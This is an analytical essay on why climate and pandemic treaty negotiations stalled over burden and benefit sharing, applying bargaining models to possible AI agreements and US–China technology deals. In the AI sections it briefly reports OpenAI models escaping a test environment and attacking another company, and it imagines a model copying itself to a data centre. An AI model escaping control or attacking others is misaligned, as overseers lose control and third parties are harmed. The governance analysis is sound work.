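The ozone fund could calculate what it owed a refrigerator factory, because switching to a new coolant has a price. The cost of cutting greenhouse gases is harder to calculate, because the cuts affect almost everything a country does with energy. Governments were arguing over who should pay even before they signed the first climate treaty in 1992, and they were still arguing in November 2026, when their annual conference ended without agreement on its main text. This dispute may have delayed agreement, but the length of the talks doesn't show by how much, because countries also had reason to leave emissions cuts to others and many governments faced strong opposition at home.

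### The line between rich and poor countries

The first treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, commits countries to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". It listed the countries that were developed in 1992, which were expected to act first. The richest of them also had to help pay for what developing countries did. Like the ozone treaty as amended two years earlier, the convention acknowledged that poorer countries' efforts would depend on the money and technology they received.

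The developed countries began with a voluntary goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. This approach quickly failed, according to *We Never Had Paris* (Gardiner 2026), a history and critique of the talks. In 1995 governments opened negotiations on binding targets and agreed at the outset that developing countries would have none.

In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign an agreement binding developed countries unless developing countries also accepted specific commitments over the same period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The protocol, concluded that December, committed developed countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but set no targets for China, India and other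 developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, objecting to its cost and to the exemption for developing countries.

The other countries had to make concessions to Russia and Japan to save the protocol. Kyoto could take effect only if it covered 55 percent of the developed countries' 1990 emissions. Without the United States, it needed Russia to join to reach that share. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after negotiators settled its text.

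### From $100 billion to $300 billion

By the time governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009, China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter, and a treaty that limited only the developed countries could no longer do much to reduce global emissions. The developed countries set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, from public and private sources. They linked this goal to meaningful cuts in emissions and openness about progress, but the conference still produced only voluntary pledges.

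The money came late. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counted about $83 billion in 2020 and almost $116 billion in 2022, the first year the total passed $100 billion. Much of this was loans. The charity Oxfam, which counts loans at far less than their face value, estimated that the 2022 total was worth at most $35 billion.

Meanwhile, countries were still arguing over the 1992 list. At Durban in 2011, they gave themselves until 2015 to negotiate an agreement that would apply to all of them. In October 2014 the American envoy, Todd Stern, called basing the agreement on the 1992 categories "a deal-breaker", according to Bernstein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice*. At the Lima conference that December, many negotiators replied that dropping the phrase "differentiated responsibilities" would destroy the trust that cooperation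 required. The compromise kept the phrase and added "in light of different national circumstances". A year later, the Paris Agreement largely ended the dispute over targets by letting every country set its own, but it still required developed countries to provide money.

A separate claim, for what negotiators call loss and damage, is older than the convention. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of small island states, that industrial countries pay into an insurance pool for countries threatened by rising seas. Rich countries feared that paying would amount to admitting liability, and the decision adopting the Paris Agreement ruled out using the agreement's article on loss and damage as a basis for compensation claims. Governments did not agree to create a fund until November 2022. Nepal's request for $20 million from the fund would cover 0.7 percent of the cost of the country's floods, according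 to an analysis cited in Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

At the Baku talks in November 2024, developing countries wanted a new goal of $1.3 trillion a year. Developed countries promised to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, and the $1.3 trillion became a broader aim for all sources of finance. The new goal is nominally three times the old one, but if prices rise by 2.5 percent a year between the two target dates, it will be worth only about twice as much. The text only encouraged countries such as China to contribute, because they were not on the 1992 list of countries obliged to pay. India's delegate dismissed the deal as an optical illusion.

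The 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, called for efforts to at least triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035, but gave no dollar figure. At the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, countries failed to decide on a proposed figure of $120 billion. It was the longest conference in the history of the talks, and it ended without agreement on the closing text, the Antalya Pact. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the final draft acknowledged that warming would probably exceed 1.5°C in the coming years, but did not explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels.

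Accounts differ on who was to blame. Carbon Brief reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft, which also lacked clear language on increasing finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union for insisting on the fossil-fuel language, and say many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. They write for Third World Network, which sides with developing countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that delegates did agree on 36 other items.

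| Dispute | Began | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether developing countries need targets | 1992 | Every country sets its own under the Paris Agreement of 2015 | 23 years |
| Payment for loss and damage | 1991 | Agreement to create a fund in 2022 | 31 years |
| The promised $100 billion a year | 2009 | First reached in 2022 | 13 years |
| A new goal to follow the $100 billion | 2015 | $300 billion a year by 2035, agreed in 2024 | 9 years |
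| A dollar figure for adaptation | 2025 | Undecided in November 2026 | Still open |

### Why it can pay to hold out

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* offers one explanation for such long disputes. In his model, two governments would both gain from an agreement, but each prefers a different version of it. Each waits for the other to give way, and both go without the benefits while they wait.

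Suppose a ten-year agreement would bring two countries a total gain of 10. Each country wants the version that gives it 7 and the other 3, and each loses 1 for every year of delay. A country that gives way gets 3, so it gains an extra 4 if the other gives way instead. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the other country has about a one in four chance or better of giving way in that time. If neither gives way at the start and both keep deciding this way, they will wait two years on average and together lose 4 of the 10 they were trying to divide.

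If the agreement instead lasts 20 years and brings the same gain each year, winning the argument is worth 8, but a year of delay still loses only 1. A one-in-eight chance of winning during that year is then enough to justify waiting, and the average delay doubles to four years. The parties therefore have more reason to hold out for better terms when an agreement will last longer.

Leaders also take longer to agree when they care more about the future. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and leaders discount future benefits by 10 percent a year. Even in the slowest outcome the model allows, they agree within a year 63 percent of the time. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the same formula would give 18 percent, and the average wait would rise from one year to five.

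Real negotiators have more than two options. They can usually compromise, and in some models this leads to agreement at once. But a government often doesn't know how badly the others need a deal, and holding out is a way to convince them that it can manage without one. Fearon lists other causes of delay, such as complicated subject matter, scientific disagreement and the time it takes to build support at home.

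He expects countries to hold out less when many are negotiating, because the others may go ahead without a stubborn one. That is difficult in the climate talks, because members have never agreed on rules for voting on major decisions. They work by consensus, so a few determined countries can block a text that most would accept. According to Chatterjee and Kung, members also couldn't agree in Antalya on how to reform decision-making, and put the matter off until the next conference.

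In Fearon's model, the country that loses least from having no agreement can hold out longest and tends to get its way. This puts the countries most at risk from climate change in a weak bargaining position. *Debating Climate Ethics* (Williston 2016), a review of a book by Gardiner and David Weisbach, cites an economist's estimate that about 90 percent of the American economy would feel little or no effect by 2070, even if warming passed 2°C. A low-lying island state could lose much of its land.

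### Whether a climate treaty should try to be fair

The American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach think negotiators should stop trying to settle questions of justice through a climate treaty. In *International Paretianism* (2013), they argue that a treaty should leave no member worse off than it would be without one. They acknowledge that this condition rules out nearly all the major proposals, including some from governments. Each state judges its own interests, so a treaty that made rich countries pay for past emissions would fail the test if those countries thought they would lose by joining.

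Posner and Weisbach don't object to helping poor countries, but they doubt that a climate treaty is the best way to do it. In *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, Bernstein (2016) quotes their warning that it would be "a cruel irony" if arguments about justice prevented an agreement, since people in poor countries would suffer most from the failure.

Posner and Weisbach's principle could require poor countries to pay rich ones. Suppose deep cuts would cost the United States 10 and bring it a benefit of 6, while bringing poorer countries a benefit of 20. The United States would need at least 4 to join, and the poorer countries would still be 16 better off if they paid it. The payment would go to the country that has emitted the most greenhouse gas. Posner and Weisbach would accept such payments if rich countries wouldn't join without them. Gardiner lists extortion among his concerns about this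 kind of reasoning.

Gardiner also questions who decides what is realistic. "The feasible is political", he writes, meaning claims about what is feasible often hide a moral failure or a choice by powerful people. When Stern called the 1992 categories a deal-breaker, he was describing a limit his own government had set. Williston adds that a rule against making anyone worse off protects the wealth the United States gained by burning fossil fuels. Posner still defends the rule on practical grounds. In his *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, he welcomes Caney's concern with feasibility but maintains that states will join an agreement only if they expect to gain.

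Bernstein argues that an unfair treaty may not bind the countries that sign it. On this view, terms can create a real obligation only if a government could accept them with full information and without pressure, and if they don't conflict with its fundamental interests. An island state that signed a weak limit on warming because it had no choice would not be obliged to obey terms that let the sea cover its territory.

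Such a treaty might not last either. In Fearon's model, lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the country with the worse deal has more reason to break it. But a country that would suffer badly without any agreement may stay in anyway. The history of the climate treaties fits this part of the model. The United States rejected Kyoto and has twice moved to leave the Paris Agreement, and Canada withdrew from Kyoto in 2011. Both rich countries objected to the cost or to what other countries were doing, while the small island states have stayed.

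The philosopher John Broome has proposed a way to cut emissions without asking anyone for a sacrifice. Because people who burn fossil fuels don't pay for the harm they cause, ending that harm could produce enough benefit to compensate everyone who loses from the change. Broome would create a World Climate Bank to borrow money for clean energy and compensation. Later generations would inherit the debt along with a safer climate. The compensation would include payments to owners of coal, oil and gas, and Bernstein questions whether those payments are just. Countries would still have to decide how to divide the gain, and Fearon's model shows that they can hold out for a better share of a gain as easily as they can over a burden.

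### How much delay the dispute caused

A common explanation for slow progress is free riding. Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, so each would prefer to let the others pay. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews, and found the evidence for this explanation weak compared with its influence. If fear of free riders were decisive, the American exit from the Kyoto Protocol should have led other countries to give up too, but most went ahead.

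Aklin and Mildenberger put more weight on conflicts within countries, between groups that would gain from climate policy and groups that would lose. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2020) describes a similar contest between owners of assets such as coal-fired power stations and owners of property that climate change threatens, such as houses on the coast. It identifies obstruction by owners of fossil-fuel assets as a major barrier to policy. This is also a dispute over shares, but the losers are coal companies and their workers. Money sent from the United States to Bangladesh would not help them, and might make the policy less popular with Americans.

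The Senate's 95–0 vote is the strongest evidence that the division between countries caused delay. But the senators had also demanded that a treaty do no serious harm to the American economy, so it isn't clear that targets for China would have persuaded them. Later events suggest that opposition at home might have been enough to keep the United States out. In 2010 the Senate abandoned a bill to cap American emissions, although Congress could have passed it without a treaty. In 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, complaining that it favoured China and India, even though it had replaced Kyoto's exemption with targets that every country set for itself.

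Several of the long disputes in the table didn't delay limits on emissions. The argument over loss and damage mainly delayed help for the victims. Governments concluded the Paris Agreement before rich countries had provided the full $100 billion, although the shortfall probably reduced trust in them. The exemption for developing countries made Kyoto quicker to negotiate, with talks taking less than three years, but it moved the dispute to the US Senate and later conferences. Finance was one of the grievances at Antalya, but the pact failed mainly over fossil fuels.

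At most, the dispute over differentiation delayed a common agreement by 18 years, the whole period between Kyoto and Paris. A narrower estimate counts only the four years from Durban to Paris, when the largest emitters were negotiating such an agreement and Stern regarded differentiation as the most important obstacle. The lower estimate seems more plausible, because there was also so much domestic opposition throughout the 18 years.

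An earlier agreement might not have cut emissions much. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1992, and Gardiner thinks both Kyoto and Paris were too weak to protect future generations. He fears that such agreements can delay serious action by creating an illusion of progress. If he is right, a quick deal that left out the difficult questions might not have saved time.

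### What a similar delay would mean for AI

Governments agreed to create the loss-and-damage fund on 20 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT ten days later. By July 2026, less than four years later, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Governments took roughly as long to negotiate the Paris Agreement after agreeing on a deadline for it in Durban. If negotiators began work on AI rules now and moved at the same speed, they would finish in late 2030, and the rules might take years more to come into force.

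Late action on climate change still helps, because every tonne of emissions avoided reduces the eventual warming. A late agreement on AI, however, could achieve very little if a developer had already lost control of a dangerous system, or if one country had become too powerful for the others to hold it to any terms.

But the climate talks are an unusually slow precedent. They involve nearly every country and most of the world's energy supply, whereas the first AI safety rules might need only the few countries that host frontier developers. Disputes over money can also end quickly when the sums are modest and both sides want a deal. The ozone fund, for example, was created within three years of the ozone treaty.

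Countries would still argue over how to divide the burden if an AI agreement left out benefit sharing. In the climate talks, the US Senate objected to which countries had to cut emissions, not to the amount of aid. A limit on the size of AI training runs would raise the same problem. If it applied equally to every country from the day of signing, it could preserve the leader's advantage, and countries that were behind might ask for room to catch up, as developing countries asked for room to grow. Offering them money or access to AI could be a safer way to win them over than an exemption, so the offer's effect on delay depends on what it replaces.

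The speed of AI development could make holding out either more or less attractive. Fearon cites the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles, who argued in 1955 that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American arms production indefinitely. Dulles therefore saw reason to wait for better terms while the arms race continued. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow might hold out for the same reason. But AI rules may become outdated within a few years, which leaves less to gain by holding out. In the earlier example, a two-year agreement would bring an average delay of about five months. Negotiators could write expiry dates into the first AI rules to shorten the delay, though they would then have to bargain again at each renewal, and the rules might lapse if those talks failed.

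Another way to save time is to agree on narrow rules first. By July 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and were stuck on how many inspections the Soviets would allow on their territory. In early August they signed a ban that left out underground tests, so each side could monitor compliance without entering the other's territory. An AI agreement could start similarly, perhaps with a duty to warn other governments when a model escapes its developer's control. But the harder part may never follow. Countries didn't adopt a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

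Under a framework convention, governments first agree on general aims and institutions, then add detailed duties in separate agreements called protocols. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published a proposal for such a convention on AI in 2024. The Council of Europe opened one for signature the same year, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't cover national defence. The time between framework and protocol has varied widely in earlier cases. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the ozone framework of 1985. The Kyoto Protocol came more than five years after the climate convention, and took another seven years to take effect.

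Fearon argues that governments have little reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they don't expect to be able to enforce, and may sign something vague for political purposes. A framework that is agreed quickly and easily can therefore be a sign that nobody expects it to constrain them. A framework for AI would be more useful if it created something that worked from the first day, such as a body with the power to inspect data centres.

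Even a vague framework can set a lasting division between countries that causes trouble later. The climate convention's list of developed countries reflected the world of 1992, and negotiators were still fighting over it after China had become the largest emitter. The ozone treaty used a better test, since a developing country kept its extra time to comply only while its use of ozone-depleting chemicals stayed below a set amount per person. An AI framework could likewise base a country's duties on something that changes over time, such as how much advanced computing power it has.

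Agreeing on safety rules first would also weaken the bargaining position of countries that want a share of the benefits, because they would have less left to withhold. Governments took a comparable risk with the pandemic agreement of 2025, which left the terms for sharing pathogens and vaccines to a later annex. The nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament had no deadline, and after 56 years they still haven't disarmed. Countries without frontier developers would therefore have good reason to demand a deadline for any protocol on benefits.

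## Vaccine sharing in the pandemic agreement

Vaccine makers need samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, but many of the countries where new viruses appear have no vaccine industry. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), using them as leverage to seek better access to the vaccines that companies made from such samples. The dispute led to a working exchange of samples for vaccines, but only for influenza. An attempt to extend the exchange to other diseases has kept a wider pandemic treaty from opening for signature.

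### Indonesia's refusal

Countries had shared flu samples through a WHO network for about 50 years, and vaccine makers could use them free of charge. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces Indonesia's refusal to share samples to its discovery that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia supplied. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2007) quotes an Indonesian official who complained of an "unfair mechanism", because nothing guaranteed that countries like his would get the vaccine.

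More people had died of H5N1 in Indonesia than anywhere else, so scientists needed to follow the virus there. Without fresh samples, they could miss changes that made it more dangerous and fall behind on tests and vaccines. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) reports that Indonesia refused to share samples for most of 2007, although it resumed some sharing that September.

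Both sides appealed to international law. Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over their genetic resources. Fidler thought the convention fit poorly because it protects resources that a country has looked after, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to eradicate it. The United States replied that withholding samples would breach the International Health Regulations, WHO's rules on reporting outbreaks. But those rules require countries to share "public health information" and do not expressly require them to share samples.

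In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six countries, including Indonesia, a total of $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccines. The offer didn't end the refusal, and in May WHO's members agreed to start negotiating a fairer system.

The 2009 flu pandemic exposed the limits of Indonesia's tactic. Countries with cases of the new H1N1 strain, even those that had supported Indonesia, shared samples without asking for anything in return. Rich countries used advance contracts to buy nearly all the vaccine. The United States promised to donate a tenth of its purchases, then said Americans at risk had to come first. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) points out that rich countries offered donations only after learning that adults needed one dose instead of two and that the virus was mild. Fidler saw no clear route to a binding exchange, and he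 expected a deadlier virus to make rich countries less willing to share.

### The exchange for influenza

In 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It works through binding contracts between WHO and the companies and laboratories that receive samples, though it isn't itself a treaty. *SMTA 2*, WHO's standard form of this contract, requires a vaccine maker to accept at least two commitments from a list. For example, the company can donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it, or reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices. WHO can negotiate these shares between 5 and 20 percent. Most flu companies also make yearly payments based on their sales of seasonal vaccine.

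*Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) reports that WHO has signed contracts with 17 companies that together would make an estimated 87 percent of the world's pandemic flu vaccine. The contracts should give WHO about 11 percent of world production, or up to 940 million doses in the first year, which would protect 470 million people if each needed two doses. The companies have also paid more than $350 million, which has supported preparations in 86 countries.

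Rawlings and her co-authors work for WHO, so they are assessing their employer's programme. The programme has money and contracts, but no flu pandemic has tested whether the doses would arrive. They acknowledge that the contracts are subject to national export laws. Several governments, not only rich ones, restricted vaccine exports during COVID-19. India halted most of its exports in 2021 when its own outbreak worsened. An AI company's promise of access for foreign users would have the same weakness, because the company's government could forbid it to provide that access.

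### From COVID-19 to an unfinished treaty

No such contracts covered COVID-19, and Fidler's prediction about a deadlier virus came true. According to Rawlings and colleagues, high-income countries could fully vaccinate 70 percent of their people within 12 months, while low-income countries had reached only 4 percent. COVAX, an international scheme to buy and distribute vaccines fairly, missed its targets. They cite an estimate, based on a model, that equal sharing would have cut infections in the first six months by about 26 percent in low-income countries and by 15 percent in high-income ones. If that is roughly right, rich countries made themselves less safe by keeping so much of the vaccine.

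In December 2021 WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty by May 2024, but they missed that deadline. A WHO draft from September 2024 still recorded the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Governments had nevertheless adopted stronger International Health Regulations in May 2024, which The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) credits with improving the detection of health threats and access to money and medical products. Those changes took effect in September 2025.

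Negotiators agreed on the main treaty text in April 2025. According to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), the last dispute was whether companies should have to share their technology or could choose to. The treaty makes sharing voluntary, calling for transfers "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reports that the United States took no part in the final talks after deciding to leave WHO.

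The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the treaty on 20 May 2025 but left the terms for exchanging samples and vaccines to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). According to Third World Network (2025), eleven countries abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran, some of them because the annex was still missing. Under the resolution in the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), the treaty opens for signature only after the assembly adopts the annex.

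### How the annex would work

Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, finds that the two main proposals, one from the Africa Group and the other from the European Union, include the same steps for sharing samples and genetic sequences of a new virus. If doctors in Uganda found one, a national laboratory would analyse it and give the sample a permanent identifier, which would stay attached to any genetic sequence taken from it. The laboratory could then send the sample to a specialist laboratory in a WHO-coordinated network, under a binding agreement on how others may use it and pass it on. The sequence would go to a WHO-recognised database, whose users would have to accept its terms.

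A participating company would sign a contract with WHO. If WHO declared a pandemic emergency, the company would have to give WHO rapid access to a share of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. The treaty text that WHO put to its assembly sets a target of 20 percent. The company would have to donate at least 10 percent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. If the company donated the minimum and made 50 million doses in a month, WHO would receive 5 million free and could buy another 5 million. WHO would distribute the doses according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

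| | Influenza framework | Planned annex |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic | Pathogens with pandemic potential, still to be defined |
| Share of production | Donate or reserve 10%, negotiable from 5% to 20% | Target of 20%, with at least 10% donated |
| Genetic sequences | Outside the contracts for samples | Included |
| Standing in December 2026 | In operation | Under negotiation |

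Including genetic sequences closes a large gap. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national rules on sharing pathogens, notes that the influenza framework's definition of biological materials excludes them. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, companies began designing vaccines from it without waiting for a sample.

The production target is more generous than the influenza contracts. But if makers of 87 percent of a vaccine signed up, as they have for influenza, WHO would still get only about 17 percent of world production. Nearly half the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so those countries would need to make or buy much of their supply, or rely on further donations.

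The assembly had asked for the annex by May 2026. That month, WHO announced that negotiations would continue, with the result due in May 2027 or at a special session in 2026. After the ninth round of talks, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, gave May 2027 as the target. Because the annex is unfinished, no country can sign or ratify the treaty as of December 2026. The treaty needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). WHO's tobacco treaty of 2003 needed only 40 and took effect 21 months after adoption. If the annex is adopted in May 2027 and ratification takes as long, the pandemic treaty would take effect in early 2029.

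### What each side wants

The countries that expect to supply samples want companies to sign binding contracts on receiving the samples. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025, and that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the September 2026 talks raised the subject. Their concern about timing makes sense, because once a company has the sequence, the supplier has nothing left to withhold, and the donations of 2009 give little reason to rely on goodwill.

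*Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), published by the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, argues against any "open" route that lets people get samples without binding duties. It also proposes delaying countries' obligations to share until enough manufacturers have joined. This resembles the proposal to make a Windfall Clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, and companies could stall either arrangement by staying out.

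The European Union and other industrialised countries that host manufacturers warn that imposing full contractual duties on every user from the earliest stage of research could slow the work and burden small companies. A university team studying how a virus spreads, for example, may never make anything to share. These countries also expect users to bypass a system that is too rigid. The European proposal would therefore build on existing laboratories and databases with different kinds of access, while the African proposal would leave supplying countries in control of their samples and raw data. In its opening remarks to the March 2026 talks, *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026), the European Union accepted that the annex should significantly improve access to vaccines, so the dispute is mainly about who takes on duties and when.

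In 2022 the main international association of research-based drug companies offered to reserve part of their production for priority groups in poorer countries during future pandemics. But companies want quick access to pathogens and predictable terms. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* describes frustration among companies that pay into the influenza framework and feel WHO takes too little notice of their comments on how to spend the money. A company that agrees to share also has reason to worry that rivals will get the same sequence elsewhere and sell all their output.

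### Whether the bargain delayed the treaty

Arguments over benefits have delayed this treaty. Its other articles have been ready since May 2025, so the annex alone accounts for the two years to May 2027. Benefits also caused some of the earlier delay, since technology transfer was the last point in dispute. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an organisation that supports developing countries, blames rich countries for refusing contracts at the time of access. But the other side has also been willing to wait. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September some delegations saw no reason to rush. This fits Fearon's argument that parties hold out longer when an agreement will last.

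Governments would not necessarily have had a strong treaty sooner without the bargain, because much of the rest of the treaty is weak. For example, it asks each country to strengthen its surveillance, but "subject to the availability of resources". A promise to share samples quickly would add much more to everyone's safety, but supplying countries will make it only in return for vaccines. Benefit sharing therefore seems necessary for agreement on this part of the treaty.

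Countries would still share some virus samples without a treaty. They shared flu viruses for decades with no legal duty to, and they did it again in 2009. A country facing an outbreak usually wants foreign laboratories to help identify the virus. The treaty would protect against another refusal to share, and its clear rules might prevent weeks of argument during an outbreak. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the treaty's architects is concerned about the delay. If a pandemic begins before the treaty takes effect, the experience of 2009 suggests that countries will probably share samples and that poor countries will again wait for vaccines.

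Governments also chose not to open the treaty for signature until they had agreed on the annex. They could have opened the finished articles for signature in 2025, much as they had adopted the stronger health regulations separately a year before. Waiting protects supplying countries from ending up like the states that gave up nuclear weapons in return for an open-ended promise of disarmament. But it also means that even uncontroversial duties now depend on the outcome of the hardest negotiation.

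### When withholding something works

A supplier can demand no more than the buyer would lose by doing without that supplier. Suppose a country has a virus sample that a company could use to make a vaccine that will earn it $1 billion. If the company can get the same virus from another country after a delay that costs it $20 million, it will pay the first country no more than $20 million for the sample.

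A country can lose this kind of leverage quickly, as Brazil did with the Zika virus in 2016. Brazilian law made it hard for foreign researchers to obtain samples, and they were negotiating terms when the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it themselves (*Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*). The United States has since sought samples through health-aid agreements with individual African governments, which gives it another way to bypass a common system.

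Love (2026) concludes in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that access to pathogens is an unreliable source of leverage, and that restricting it hinders science. Love, who works for a group that campaigns for affordable medicines, proposes that governments impose the duty to share when a company seeks approval to sell its vaccine. Governments would then no longer need to prove which sample or sequence the company had used. This would work best for countries whose markets companies can't afford to lose, but many of those are rich countries that already get vaccines first, so they would have to use their leverage on behalf of others.

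### What countries without frontier AI could withhold

Some countries without frontier developers have more leverage than Indonesia did. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Developers can't easily go elsewhere, and they need new chips every few years, so the leverage would last. But the Netherlands and Taiwan are rich and depend on American protection. Most of the countries with the best claim to help on grounds of fairness have no comparable leverage.

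Poorer countries supply data, workers who label it, minerals, and sites for data centres, but all of these have substitutes. Data gives these countries especially little bargaining power because a developer that has copied a collection of text or medical records doesn't need to ask for it again, whereas each new outbreak requires new samples.

Love's proposal suggests using permission to sell as leverage instead. A government could require AI companies to contribute to a common fund or accept outside testing before they offered their services to its citizens. India or the European Union might succeed alone, but a small country probably couldn't, because a company would lose little by leaving. A group of African states could set the same terms together, though their leverage would be limited while few of their people could afford a subscription. Refusing permission would also deny their own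 citizens the technology they wanted to share in.

A country can also refuse to join common safety rules. If the rules need to cover every place where someone might train a dangerous model, they need that country's consent, which no other country can give. Today the threat to refuse is weak for most countries, since they couldn't host a frontier developer without imported chips. It would grow if training became cheaper or chips easier to get.

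The closest match to a virus sample may be early warning of danger, such as evidence that a model has helped someone plan an attack or has copied itself to a local data centre. Other governments would want that evidence quickly, and the country that found it might be the only one to have it. If that country withheld it, everyone would be in danger, including its own people, just as Indonesia's refusal to share samples put Indonesians at risk. Rewarding each report could also encourage governments to hold back the next one until they had a better offer. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring countries to share warnings unconditionally, as the health regulations do for information about outbreaks. Countries could bargain with access to their markets instead.

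## Proposed technology deals between the United States and China

Most countries can bargain over AI only with their markets or their consent to common rules. China builds advanced AI itself, so it can also threaten to overtake the United States or agree to slow down. The United States might be able to persuade it to slow down by sharing technology. A formal model from 2022 suggests that this can sometimes work between a leader and its main rival, and three later proposals describe what the two countries might exchange. They all share the problem that a country that won decisively could break its promises afterwards.

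### Trading discoveries for restraint

Stafford and Trager, who used the nuclear treaty as a case study, model a race between two countries. In each round, a country chooses whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce an immediately useful discovery. Any discovery might also be the breakthrough that ends the race, though nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take. Research also sometimes causes an accident that hurts both countries.

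The countries can avoid a race if the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares some of its results. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either country breaks the deal, they stop cooperating for good. The leader can pursue the breakthrough without competition, and the laggard receives tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting.

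The leader keeps the breakthrough for itself. The laggard has agreed to lose the race in return for what it receives along the way.

A promise of cash can fail in cases where this trade succeeds. Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stay idle, gains one step on it each year, and knows that a country five steps behind wouldn't race. Once the lead reaches five steps, the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so when it is four steps behind, it would rather race while it still has a chance. The leader then has no reason to pay that year either, and the same reasoning applies at three steps and at every smaller lead. A single large payment does no better, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

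Shared knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard never falls further behind. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again with as good a chance as it had before, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The deal therefore depends on a form of power sharing. Stafford and Trager also mention monitored access as compensation, but a country that can use a model without learning how to build one will still fall behind, so access would probably have the same weakness as cash.

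Cash can still work if discoveries come slowly, because the payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases only cash works. Sharing technology works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. Discoveries in AI come quickly, but the breakthrough is not far off if Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is right. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gives the end of 2028 as his median date for AI to take over AI research entirely.

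### Why the gap matters

Whether both countries want the deal depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each round of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough, so a country working alone needs 25 rounds on average to reach it. A discovery is worth 0.9 a round if only one country has it, or 0.45 to each if both do. Winning the race is worth 1 a round from then on, and losing is worth -4.

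With these figures, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader has too little to fear from a race and prefers to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect doesn't always appear. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything, and when accidents are harmful enough, even a leader that is far ahead will share technology to keep its rival from experimenting.

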